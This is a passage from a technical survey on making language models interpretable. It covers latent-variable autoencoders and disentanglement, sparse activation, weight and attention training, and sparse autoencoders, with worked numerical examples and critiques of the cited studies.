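KL = ½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

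A mean of 1 and a variance of 1 give ½(1 + 1 − 1 − 0) = 0.5 nats, where a nat is about 1.44 bits. The divergence is zero only if the encoder outputs the prior, and that dimension then carries no information about the sentence. Averaged over sentences, the divergence is an upper limit on the information in z. If each of the 32 dimensions has an average divergence of 0.5 nats, z carries at most 16 nats, enough to tell apart about 9 million equally likely sentences.

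A high weight β makes the Gaussians of different sentences overlap, which leaves fewer gaps between them but makes exact reconstruction harder.

### When the decoder ignores the latent vector

GPT-2 can predict much of a sentence from its earlier words, so early in training, when z is still mostly noise, using z may increase the divergence term more than it reduces the reconstruction loss. This leads to posterior collapse, where the encoder learns to output the prior for every sentence and the decoder learns to ignore z. Neither can then lower the loss by using z unless the other does too.

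The total loss can look normal after a collapse, because the decoder still predicts text well. A near-zero divergence reveals the collapse. Swapping the latent vectors of two sentences also leaves the predictions unchanged, and text generated from z alone is fluent but unrelated to the original sentence.

Zhang uses two common remedies for posterior collapse. One repeatedly raises β from 0 to 1, so that the model has periods in which using z is only lightly penalised. The other replaces the KL divergence of each dimension with max(λ, KL). With λ = 0.5, a dimension with mean 1 and variance 1 receives the same penalty as an empty one. This removes the incentive to empty the dimension, but doesn't force the decoder to use it.

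A third remedy is to weaken the decoder, for example by hiding some of the earlier words during training. The decoder then has to rely on z for the missing information, but the text it produces may also be less fluent.

Zhang's T5VQVAE instead avoids the problem by replacing the encoder's vector for each token with the nearest of 10,000 learned vectors. With a uniform prior over these vectors, the divergence is always ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats per token, so the encoder can't lower it by discarding information. However, this model keeps one latent vector per token instead of one per sentence.

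### Why independence does not separate concepts

Even if z follows the prior perfectly, so that its dimensions are independent, they need not match concepts. Suppose sentiment z₁ and formality z₂ are independent and each follows a standard Gaussian. Rotating them by 45 degrees (and flipping one axis) gives

u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2, u₂ = (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The two rotated coordinates are also independent standard Gaussians, but changing sentiment alone by 1 changes both by 0.71. A decoder that first undoes the rotation produces the same texts with the same probabilities, so the right pair cannot be identified from unlabelled text alone. SIGReg's Gaussian target is also unchanged by rotation.

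Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version. For any two or more independent variables with a probability density, infinitely many one-to-one transformations leave the joint distribution unchanged but make every new variable depend on every old one. The theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones. In that case, we can transform each uniform variable into a Gaussian, rotate, and transform the results back into uniform variables.

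Disentanglement without labels is therefore impossible unless we make assumptions about both the model and the data. The assumptions about the model must favour some solutions, and those about the data must ensure that these solutions are correct. For example, if the data are a linear mixture of independent, non-Gaussian signals, independent component analysis can recover the signals. Labels for the concepts also remove the ambiguity, and weaker supervision, such as knowing how certain factors relate across examples, can help.

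The usual methods might still happen to make suitable assumptions. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image datasets. The random seed and the strength of the penalty seemed to matter more than the method, and the researchers found no way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels. Stronger penalties generally made the dimensions of the sampled latent vectors less correlated, but made those of the encoder's means, which people normally use as the representation, more correlated. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer follow-up, also reports that the metrics do not always agree on what counts as disentangled.

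### Regions for sentence roles

Zhang supplies the missing information with labels from an automatic tool, which marks who does what in short science sentences. In "animals require oxygen for survival", "animals" is the agent, "require" the predicate and "oxygen" the thing required. Zhang treats each pair of a role and a word, such as agent–animals, as a region of the latent space. This region should be a convex cone, which means that the sum of any two vectors in it is also in it.

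The first model learns a prior that depends on the sequence of roles, and its encoder reads the roles and the words. The regions overlapped considerably. When Zhang added the vectors of two sentences that shared a role-word pair, the decoded sentence kept that pair less than half the time in some cases.

Zhang also trained a decision tree to tell regions apart, then edited sentences by changing the dimensions the tree used. This turned "cause" into "mean" in 71 of 100 sentences. But the edits often changed more than their target. For example, moving "water is a kind of substance" towards "something" produced "absorbing something is a kind of process". The tree separated these two regions with 95% accuracy but only 48% recall, so the accuracy must come largely from an imbalance between the classes.

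Zhang added a flow to separate the regions better. The flow is an invertible network that maps the sentence vectors of a frozen autoencoder to new vectors. Training pushes the new vectors towards one standard Gaussian or, when it uses labels, pushes each vector towards a narrower Gaussian around the centre of its region.

| | Optimus | Flow without labels | Flow with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling four agents apart | 97.2% | 93.8% | 97.9% |
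| Telling four predicates apart | 91.1% | 86.9% | 92.2% |
| Smoothness of interpolation | 0.220 | 0.251 | 0.282 |

The first two rows give the accuracy of a classifier that uses neighbouring vectors. Smoothness is the direct distance between two sentences divided by the total distance covered by the sentences decoded between them, so a direct path scores 1. The frozen autoencoder scored 0.259 for smoothness without a flow. Imposing a Gaussian shape therefore didn't improve smoothness by itself, but using the labels did, as we would expect from the theorem.

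The gains in separation over Optimus are about one percentage point, but a single example suggests that control may have improved more. On the way from "humans require freshwater for survival" to "animals require food to survive", the labelled flow kept "require" at every step, whereas Optimus's intermediate sentences used "produce", "convert" and "eat".

### How much of the sentence survives

Optimus reconstructed "a bee is a kind of living thing" as "a frog is a kind of amphibian", preserving the sentence pattern but losing the content. Zhang used a separate encoder and latent vector for grammar so that the other vector could mainly encode words. BLEU, which measures overlap with the original wording from 0 to 1, rose from 0.35 to 0.65.

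That improvement depends on a weak baseline. In a later comparison, where several other models have exactly the same scores as before, a pretrained Optimus with the same latent size scored 0.68. T5VQVAE scored 0.82, probably partly because it has a vector for every token.

The loss is also large when the model has to draw a conclusion from two premises. An ordinary T5 scored 0.57 on this task, compared with 0.46 for T5VQVAE, 0.35 for a T5 with a single sentence vector, and at most 0.08 for Optimus.

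### Regions for inference types

Zhang also labelled 5,134 inferences with ten types. In argument substitution, for example, "milk is a kind of liquid" and "liquids can flow" give "milk can flow". Putting the type's name before the premises raised the BLEU score of an ordinary T5 from 0.57 to 0.61. Some gain is expected, because the annotation hints at the correct conclusion by describing how it follows from the premises. When Zhang asked for other types, GPT-4o judged that 63% of the conclusions matched the requested type and 67% were consistent with the premises.

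A later model encodes the types, or rules, in a 32-dimensional latent space. One encoder reads 12 solved examples that use the same rule, and the decoder receives the average of their latent vectors. A second encoder learns the prior, and a classifier has to recover the rule from that prior. With a high weight on the classifier, the rules formed clear clusters. But both encoders receive the rule's name as input, so the clusters may only show that the encoders can copy that name into the latent space.

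Stronger separation also didn't mean better reasoning. These are the accuracies for the best way of connecting z to the decoder:

| Weight on the classifier | Mathematics | Mathematics with new variable names | Syllogisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learned prior | 38.9% | 2.0% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 66.4% | 1.9% | 86% |
| 1.0 | 50.6% | 2.1% | 33% |

A moderate weight helped in mathematics, but the model failed almost completely when the variables had unfamiliar names. Zhang acknowledges that the decoders tend to memorise patterns from training.

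### Faithful or regular

Latent diffusion models need more than good reconstruction from their latent space, because after learning to encode and decode text, they train a second model to generate new latent vectors from noise. *DiLaDiff* (Lemercier, Geffner and colleagues, 2026) compresses texts of 1,024 tokens into 512 latent vectors. It normalises the vectors, hides parts of them and adds noise to the encoder's input, rather than using a divergence term. During training, it also replaces the whole latent input with noise 75% of the time.

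| Regularisation | Tokens recovered | Quality of new text (MAUVE) |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 69.4% | 0.82 |
| Medium | 75.2% | 0.71 |
| Weak | 81.1% | 0.24 |
| Strong, but latent input replaced only 50% of the time | 92.2% | 0.21 |

MAUVE measures how closely a collection of generated texts resembles human writing, with 1 as the best score. The same kind of decoder without latent vectors recovered 45.2% of tokens and scored 0.74, so the two autoencoders that reconstructed text most accurately generated much worse text than this decoder did.

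In a version with medium regularisation and no compression, the decoder scored 0.90 on the latent vectors of real texts but 0.14 on generated vectors, so the low score comes from the generated vectors rather than the decoder. Training only for reconstruction pushes the vectors of different texts apart, and the second model then can't learn where the usable vectors lie.

In the strongly regularised space, adding more noise to a latent vector gradually changed the meaning of the decoded text and replaced some words with synonyms. This regularity is useful, but Lemercier and colleagues don't assign concepts to directions or regions of the space, and the theorem of Locatello and colleagues implies that regularity alone would not do so.

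### Models without a bottleneck

A general-purpose language model has no single vector to regularise. The hidden states of gpt-oss-120b for a prompt of 1,000 tokens contain about 100 million numbers. Compressing the prompt into 768 numbers would probably lose names, figures and other details the model needs, since Optimus couldn't reliably preserve one short sentence.

Adding a latent vector to an already trained model is easier, but makes collapse more likely. *Uncovering Latent Reasoning Strategies in Language Models* (Altabaa and Lafferty, 2026) tried to use such a vector to select a strategy, for example one of several ways to sort a list. The model's hidden states already contained information about the strategy, but the model could predict its own answers perfectly well without the new vector, so leaving it unused was an optimal solution from the start. With the standard loss, the divergence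 collapsed and the vector had little relation to the strategy.

Their remedy gives more weight to tokens that the original model finds hard to predict. If three tokens have losses of 2, 0.1 and 0.1 nats, weights proportional to these losses give the first token 91% of the total weight. This assumes that a model is most uncertain where it chooses a strategy, and that later tokens mostly follow from that choice. The theorem requires an assumption of this kind about the data. On a benchmark of algorithmic tasks, the vector came to match known strategies without strategy labels in training, and the distribution of the model's answers stayed roughly the same.

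The method lets an operator choose between strategies. But the generator can still attend to every hidden state of the prompt, so information can bypass the new vector, as it can through the unlabelled channel in a concept bottleneck.

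## Training for sparse activations, weights and attention

Sparse training directly restricts the routes information can take through a language model, whereas adding a latent vector leaves all the existing routes open. It limits how many neurons can be active at once, how many weights can be nonzero, or how many tokens attention can read from. It needs no labels because the model learns what each remaining part represents, but these parts may not match concepts a person can name.

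### Why a limit might separate concepts

Suppose a feed-forward block should add the vector a to the hidden state in legal texts and b in medical texts. It has three neurons, which write a + b, a − b and b − a. Activating neurons 1 and 2 at strength 0.5 gives a, and activating neurons 1 and 3 at strength 0.5 gives b, so the block works perfectly even though neuron 1 responds to both subjects. If only one neuron can be active at a time, the block can't produce a or b alone, because a second neuron is needed to cancel the unwanted part. Training therefore favours having one neuron write a and another write b.

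This argument assumes that the block has at least as many neurons as concepts. Otherwise, some neurons have to represent several concepts however sparse the activations are, so these methods usually widen the network as well.

Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense block with 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse block with 8,192. Each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron mixed about 150 sparse ones. One dense neuron combined body parts after "own", verbs after "they" and expressions of time after "upon". Some mixing was unavoidable, since matching each sparse neuron to 20 dense ones gives an average of 8,192 × 20/1,024 = 160 sparse neurons per dense neuron. A more informative result is that a dense neuron's weights resembled a weighted average of the weights of the sparse neurons it mixed, with a cosine similarity of about 0.60, compared with 0.15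 for a shuffled control. Compression can therefore produce polysemantic neurons in the way the theory of superposition predicts, although a block trained to imitate another may differ from one trained on text.

### Softmax linear units

Before their work on toy models, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried to discourage superposition by changing the function that computes neuron activations. The usual function, GeLU, roughly multiplies each neuron's input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends only on that input. A softmax linear unit, or SoLU, makes this number depend on the whole layer:

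SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

This turns (4, 0, 0, 0) into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0), but turns (2, 2, 2, 2), which has the same length, into (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). A concept represented by one neuron keeps almost all of its size, while one spread evenly over four neurons shrinks to a quarter.

SoLU alone seemed to make neurons much easier to interpret, but the models predicted only as well as ordinary models 30–50% smaller. Adding LayerNorm, which subtracts the average activation and divides by the standard deviation, recovered the lost performance. With it, models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models within 5% of their size.

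LayerNorm can also undo the suppression. For example, if four neurons have an input of 2 and four have an input of 0, SoLU shrinks the 2s to 0.44. LayerNorm then turns the eight values into four 1s and four −1s, as it would have done with the original inputs. Elhage and colleagues concluded that superposition was probably returning through small activations. They also showed that LayerNorm cancels the softmax's denominator, so the competition between neurons changes the activations a researcher inspects but doesn't affect the model's output.

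Evaluators inspected each neuron's activations before LayerNorm, without knowing which model it came from, and looked for a single rule that explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, they found one for about 60% of SoLU neurons and 35% of ordinary ones. In the 64-layer model, they found one for 42% and 33%, a gap that could be due to chance because only 60 neurons were tested from each model. A 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the SoLU and ordinary models, so part of the improvement did not come from SoLU.

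Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about this test because it ignores weak activations. A neuron can respond to one concept when strongly active and to several others when weakly active, and an architecture that favours large activations may just move the other concepts into the weak activations.

### Keeping the eight strongest neurons

The Sparse Transformer of Korznikov and colleagues uses a hard limit instead:

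output = V_out · TopK(ReLU(V_in · x))

V_in and V_out are weight matrices. ReLU sets negative activations to zero, and TopK keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero. With K = 2, TopK turns (3, 0.5, 2, 1) into (3, 0, 2, 0). Rescaling can't restore an activation that is exactly zero, so TopK closes the loophole that LayerNorm left open.

The main model has five layers, 256-dimensional hidden states and K = 8. Its automated interpretability score was 0.866, well above the scores of the dense models matched to it on loss and on width. Korznikov and colleagues also examined 20 random neurons by hand, including their weak activations, and found a specific pattern for each, such as verbs of planning, the moral at the end of a story or loud noises. The automated test, however, may give weak activations too little weight, because it chose active passages in proportion to their activation.

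To measure the cost in prediction, they trained every combination of seven widths and five settings of K, including no limit, and fitted the formula

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons per block divided by 256. By this formula, a model can tighten K from 64 to 8 without losing performance if its blocks become about 2.3 times wider. Korznikov and colleagues see this as a possible route to larger interpretable models.

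The factor of 2.3 is optimistic because it compares two models that are both sparse. Compared with a dense model, the main model needs eight times as many neurons to reach the same loss. The fit is also rough. It predicts a loss of 1.441 for the main model, which reached 1.466. This error of 0.025 is more than half of the 0.044 increase in loss that the formula predicts from reducing K from 64 to 8 at that width.

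Extra width also uses more compute, because a top-k block has to compute all 8,192 activations to find the largest eight. Korznikov and colleagues point out that mixture-of-experts models widen their feed-forward blocks by 8 to 64 times without a proportional increase in compute, but those models choose their experts before running them.

Dead neurons, which almost never activate, are another obstacle. Inactive neurons were reset to random values every 1,000 steps, but 3.5% of the main model's neurons were still dead at the end of training. With twice the width and the same K, 22.9% were dead. Widening the blocks to compensate for a tight limit therefore becomes less effective as they get wider.

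### Small circuits of neurons

A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce a particular behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues looked for the neurons that lead their model to predict "eat" after the sentence about hungry Jack. When they kept 11 of the model's 40,960 neurons and set the rest to zero, "eat" retained 95% of its original probability. Setting only those 11 to zero reduced the probability to 20% of its original value, while setting 11 random neurons to zero left it almost unchanged.

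They repeated this for 15 more sentences. In 15 of the 16 cases, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached 95%, and the median size was 12. But a small circuit may be only one of several routes to the same answer. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", yet without them the model still gave the word about 90% of its original probability. Stopping the model from predicting "mirror" would require finding the other routes too.

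The circuits also leave out attention, which stayed dense and intact throughout these tests, so some of the computation could happen there, where the top-k rule doesn't apply. Korznikov and colleagues also didn't look for circuits in their dense models. This comparison matters because *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, by Arora, Wu and colleagues, found that computations in ordinary language models can be described as sparsely using neurons as using the features of a sparse autoencoder. Small circuits alone are thus weak evidence that special training helps. The interpretability scores are better evidence, but they come from a five-layer model trained on children's stories, and its neurons mostly track surface patterns and simple events.

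### Setting most weights to zero

Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, thousands of connections between neurons can make a computation hard to follow. To limit these connections, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code in which as few as one weight in 1,000 was nonzero (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). They also limited the activations, but less strictly, keeping a quarter of them at each point.

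After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The optimiser still computes an update for the zeroed weights, so a weight can become nonzero again if its update is large enough. The number of weights they keep starts high and falls over the first half of training.

The limit is also a reason to expect the individual entries of the residual stream, or channels, to be meaningful. We can rotate an ordinary transformer's residual stream freely, but rotating a weight-sparse model's would generally turn a few nonzero weights into many, so the limit favours particular axes.

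Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they pruned the model to a circuit:

1. Every neuron, attention channel, and point where a block reads from or writes to a residual channel counts as a node. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge.
2. Each node gets a switch. A node that is switched off keeps its average activation from the training data.
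3. An optimiser adjusts the switches to minimise the task loss plus a penalty on the number of active nodes.
4. The circuit is the smallest set of nodes that reaches a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

Circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. Switching off only the circuit's nodes badly damaged performance on the task. Sparser weights gave smaller circuits but worse prediction. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and predicted better.

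### How one circuit closes a string

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In code such as print("hello"), the model has to close the string with the kind of mark that opened it. An early feed-forward block computes two numbers from each token, a detector that is positive for either opening mark and a classifier that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

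A later attention head uses the detector to locate the opening mark and copies the classifier's value from it. Suppose, for example, that there are ten tokens, and the opening mark gets an attention score of 4 while every other token gets 0. The softmax then gives the opening mark e⁴/(e⁴ + 9), or 86% of the attention. If its classifier value is 1 and the other tokens' values are 0, the head outputs 0.86. With output weights of 2 for a double mark and −2 for a single one, their scores are 1.72 and −1.72, which gives the double mark a probability of 97%. If the opening mark is single, its classifier value is −1, so the head's output and both scores change sign.

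The two neurons and two attention channels in this circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, but the circuit uses only 9 of them. The others may serve other purposes. Gao and colleagues found that only some of the nodes had a single meaning across all the training data.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It averages a signal for opening brackets over all earlier tokens and chooses two if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the 0.1 for a single bracket in 10 tokens. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would close only one bracket in long nested lists, and it did. An unmatched bracket in an earlier code comment had the opposite effect, making the model close two brackets when only one was needed. These successful predictions are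 stronger evidence for the explanation than the circuit's small size alone. Dense models of similar ability also made mistakes on long lists, which suggests that they may use a similar method.

### Cost and instability

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of similar ability. GPUs are built to multiply dense blocks of numbers and gain little when most of the numbers are scattered zeros. At 100 times the compute, training a sparse equivalent of gpt-oss-120b would take more than 200 million H100-hours. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to match frontier models, and they had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable.

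Stable training also required limiting the size of the gradients and increasing the learning rate gradually at the start. Many neurons died, even though each neuron in most models kept at least four nonzero weights. The models also had a dense table of which token tends to follow which, so that the few nonzero weights could be used for more interesting computations. The table handles part of the prediction, but it is easy to read.

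In the forum post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of the method's developers says that having to train a new model is a downside, but accepts it because the circuits are so clean. Training a sparse model alongside a finished dense one may offer a way around this, with small networks called bridges translating between their hidden states. In a preliminary test, Gao and colleagues changed the classifier for quotation marks in a sparse model, translated the change and applied it to the dense model, which became much more likely to write a single quotation mark. Bridges could let researchers study a few important behaviours of a dense model without building an equally capable sparse one.

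### When pruning invents a circuit

The pruning procedure may find a circuit that solves the task differently from the full model. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained weight-sparse models on simple stories and confirmed that their circuits were usually smaller than a dense model's, but on one of the three tasks only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits.

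Drori then pruned a model for a nonsense task, in which it had to write "is" after a sentence about a man and "when" after one about a woman. About 30 nodes were enough for an accuracy above 95%, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she". Training gave the model no reason to learn this rule, so the pruning optimiser had probably assembled the circuit from parts that do other things.

Some nodes changed meaning. One was active for male names in the full model but for female names after pruning. In another case, pruning removed the mechanism an attention head uses to find the name in the sentence.

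Such circuits can also fail on new examples. In one task, the model had to choose between "him" and "her" for the first of two people, who were always of different genders in the pruning data. A circuit could solve this by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second person's gender. Many of the 77 successful pruning runs seem to have produced circuits that use this shortcut, because those circuits almost always failed when both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right answer an average probability of 81% in those cases.

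Normalisation again provides a loophole. Removing most nodes reduces the norm of the final hidden state, so the last normalisation step magnifies whatever the circuit still contributes. When Drori fixed the scaling at its value in the full model, the circuits became much larger but didn't reliably generalise better.

Drori set removed nodes to zero, while Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, so the problem may be less severe in the original work. However, when Drori used averages, the circuits for "he" and "she" needed about 100 nodes. The findings cast doubt on the pruning procedure, but not necessarily on sparse weights, so the factor of 16 needs to be confirmed with a stricter procedure.

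### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied, without pruning, when each weight matters. They set one weight in a feed-forward block to zero and recorded which predictions changed most. A language model then read the passages containing those predictions and wrote up to 100 short Python functions, each a guess about where the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

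To test a function that predicts where a weight matters, they removed the weight everywhere except at the predicted positions, then removed it only at those positions. Suppose removing the weight everywhere raises the loss by 0.0010, keeping it only at the predicted positions raises the loss by 0.0001, and keeping it only at the other positions raises the loss by 0.0008. The predicted positions then recover 90% of the effect, and the others recover 20%. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. A weight passes if its score is at least 0.75 and the function picks out no more than half of all positions.

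| Model | Passes on the text used to write the function | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python code, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Simple stories, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Simple stories, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models, from Gao and colleagues and from Drori, did much better than the dense ones, especially on the strictest test. The two models trained on simple stories are the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Using a different language model to write the functions changed the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but not the ranking of the four models.

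For example, one neuron in the Python model responds to numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. Some of these weights matter for single-digit numbers, some for two-digit numbers and others for three-digit numbers.

Part of the gap may come from the size of the effects rather than from clearer meanings. A dense model has so many weights that removing one hardly changes the loss, which makes any explanation hard to confirm. Even in the sparse models, most nonzero weights failed. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim say that the great majority of parameters in the sparse models have an explanation, but they reach this majority by counting weights that are zero. But their functions can describe only nearby tokens, so some of the weights that failed may have a clear but more abstract role. Even a successful function explains only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

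### Removing links between tokens

The attention blocks can be made sparse after ordinary training. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to every link through which one token can read from another. The gate is open with probability

σ(q · k) = 1/(1 + e^(−q · k))

where q is the reading token's query and k is the other token's key. A dot product of 2 opens the gate 88% of the time, and one of −5 less than 1% of the time. A closed gate blocks the link completely, whereas ordinary attention always lets a little information through.

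Instead of choosing the weight of a penalty, they set the highest prediction loss they would accept, τ, and trained the model on

expected number of open links + λ × (prediction loss − τ)

The coefficient λ rises while the prediction loss is above τ and falls while it is below. Training therefore keeps removing links until prediction begins to worsen. Adjusting λ this way also helps with instability. When one model's loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, the pressure to remove links eased automatically until the model recovered.

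| | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Highest accepted loss | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links still open | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one H100 chip | 7 days | 14 days |

The final losses were within 0.01 of the accepted values. A loss increase of 0.04 raises perplexity by about 4%, which is small but not zero. In a text of 64 tokens, each GPT-2 attention head has 2,080 possible links, including each token's link to itself, and would keep only about five. OLMo-7B largely kept its scores on standard benchmarks.

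Draye and colleagues then counted the components needed to explain 90% of a model's preference for the right answer. To copy a sequence of letters, the original GPT-2 needed 61 attention heads and the sparse version 9, most of which showed the regular pattern expected for copying. Across all tasks, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

The reduction in connections is less impressive than it looks, because a model that keeps under 1% of its connections can't have a circuit with many of them. The number of attention heads is a better test because the method doesn't limit it directly, and it falls by much less.

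The sparse model's circuits also differ from those of the original. The two versions of GPT-2 shared only 40–50% of their most important heads. For individual links, the overlap was 5–10%, compared with 2–5% when heads were matched at random. Draye and colleagues intended this reorganisation, but as a result, a circuit found in the sparse version doesn't explain how the original model works. To rely on the explanation, a developer would have to deploy the sparse version.

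Nothing limits how much information each remaining link carries, and the feed-forward blocks stay dense. The model could therefore send several concepts through one link or shift computation into the feed-forward blocks, and counting heads and links would not reveal either. Training new probes on the information passing through the remaining links, before and after the change, could show whether each link carries fewer concepts.

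The main experiments used texts of at most 512 tokens. In a preliminary test with texts of up to 8,192 tokens, a sparse model with 1 billion parameters and its dense counterpart both found hidden facts with about 92% accuracy. Draye and colleagues didn't test whether the sparse model's circuits were simpler at that length.

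## Sparse autoencoders, and fitting the model to them

Unlike sparse training, a sparse autoencoder leaves the model unchanged. It learns to rewrite the hidden states at one layer as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions are also learned, and people or language models name them afterwards by reading the texts that activate them.

### One hidden state, step by step

The common top-k design has an encoder and a decoder:

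z = TopK(E h + b)

ĥ = D z + c

The encoder matrix E gives every dictionary entry a score for the hidden state h. As in the Sparse Transformer, the top-k rule keeps only the K largest scores. The columns of D are the dictionary entries, each a unit vector. The decoder multiplies each entry by its score and adds up the results. The offsets b and c are learned. Training adjusts only the autoencoder, to minimise the squared distance between h and its reconstruction ĥ. Older designs penalise the sum of the scores instead of using the top-k rule.

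For example, a model might have three-dimensional hidden states and a dictionary of four entries, with K = 2 and no offsets. The hidden state h = (2, 1, 0.4) comes from a French legal text that briefly mentions housing.

| Entry | Direction | Encoder weights | Score | After top-k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal text | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, −0.75) | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| French | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
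| Housing | (0, 0, 1) | (−1.5, 0, 1) | −2.6 | 0 |
| Tenancy law | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (0, 0, 1.25) | 0.5 | 0 |

The reconstruction is 1.7 × (1, 0, 0) + 1 × (0, 1, 0) = (1.7, 1, 0). It falls short of h by (0.3, 0, 0.4), a squared error of 0.25, or about 5% of the squared length of h. With K = 3, "tenancy law" would stay active at 0.5 and add exactly the missing (0.3, 0, 0.4).

The encoder weights differ from the directions because the entries overlap. If the encoder took the dot product of h with each direction, "tenancy law" would score 1.52 and displace "French".

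A text purely about tenancy law might have the hidden state (1.2, 0, 1.6). The scores are then 0, 0, −0.2 and 2, and the reconstruction is perfect. But the "legal text" entry is inactive even though the text is legal, because the narrower entry already represents the legal content. Researchers call this feature absorption. The training objective rewards it, since using one entry instead of two leaves room for another. Anyone using the "legal text" entry to detect legal texts would miss this one.

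### Layer, width and sparsity

Sparse autoencoders are often trained on middle and later layers because features there tend to be more abstract than those in early layers. The dictionary typically has 16 to 64 times as many entries as the hidden state has dimensions. Wider dictionaries reconstruct the hidden state better, but they can split a broad feature into several narrow ones.

Keeping more entries active also improves reconstruction, but it lengthens the description and can make the dictionary less reproducible. In GPT-2, raising K from 32 to 80 increased the explained variance (1 minus the squared error divided by the variance of the hidden states) from 0.862 to 0.902. According to *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, it also raised the share of features that almost never reappear when training starts from another seed, from 5.3% to 11.8%.

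Training a sparse autoencoder takes modest compute. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of 73,728 entries on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers and 2,304-dimensional hidden states. Each dictionary took about 12 hours on a single A100 chip, a tiny fraction of the compute that Steerling-8B needed.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

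Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that training a dictionary twice with different random seeds often produces different features. For a feed-forward block of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, two dictionaries of about 131,000 entries that differed only in their seed shared only 30% of their features. If a dictionary listed the features a model really uses, both runs should have produced the same list. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a dictionary is a useful way to break up hidden states but not a complete list of the model's features.

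The strongest reply comes from the GPT-2 study, which compared 96 autoencoders with 16,384 entries each. A feature counted as reappearing in another run if that run had an entry whose cosine similarity to it was at least 0.7. On average, features reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% in at most 5%. The 75% doesn't contradict the 30%, because the models and dictionary sizes differ.

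Removing the stable features damaged the reconstructions and the model's predictions much more than removing the unstable ones. The unstable features were active less than half as often, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Unstable features also tended to track superficial patterns. Their automatically generated descriptions mentioned a substring in 39% of cases, compared with 11% for stable features.

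The unstable features were not just noise, because together they spanned nearly the same subspace in each run even though their individual directions changed. An experiment on artificial data shows how this can happen. The data was 32-dimensional and built from 80 ordinary features and 20 features confined to a single plane. Autoencoders recovered the 80 ordinary features almost perfectly from every seed, but the features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time. When many features crowd into a plane, several sets of directions fit the data about equally well. This is a local version of the ambiguity behind the impossibility theorem for unlabelled disentanglement. The experiment shows that crowding is enough to cause instability, but not that it explains every unstable feature in GPT-2.

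Longer training reduced the instability, but about 8% of features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens. The older design with a penalty on the scores had almost no unstable features, but its explained variance was 0.833, compared with 0.892 for top-k at similar sparsity. Another remedy was to pool the features from several runs, keep those most likely to reappear and train the result briefly. This gave a more stable dictionary with nearly the usual explained variance, but the method requires training several autoencoders first.

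Reproducibility scores also need a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries from different seeds is still within 1.5% of the similarity between random dictionaries.

### The case for real features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the stronger claim that a true list of features exists. They assume that every hidden state is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, or dictionary, that the feature directions don't overlap too much, and that the data contain enough different combinations of features. They prove that no other dictionary can describe all the hidden states with fewer than K entries at a time. A dictionary with fewer entries in total must sometimes use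 at least 2K at a time.

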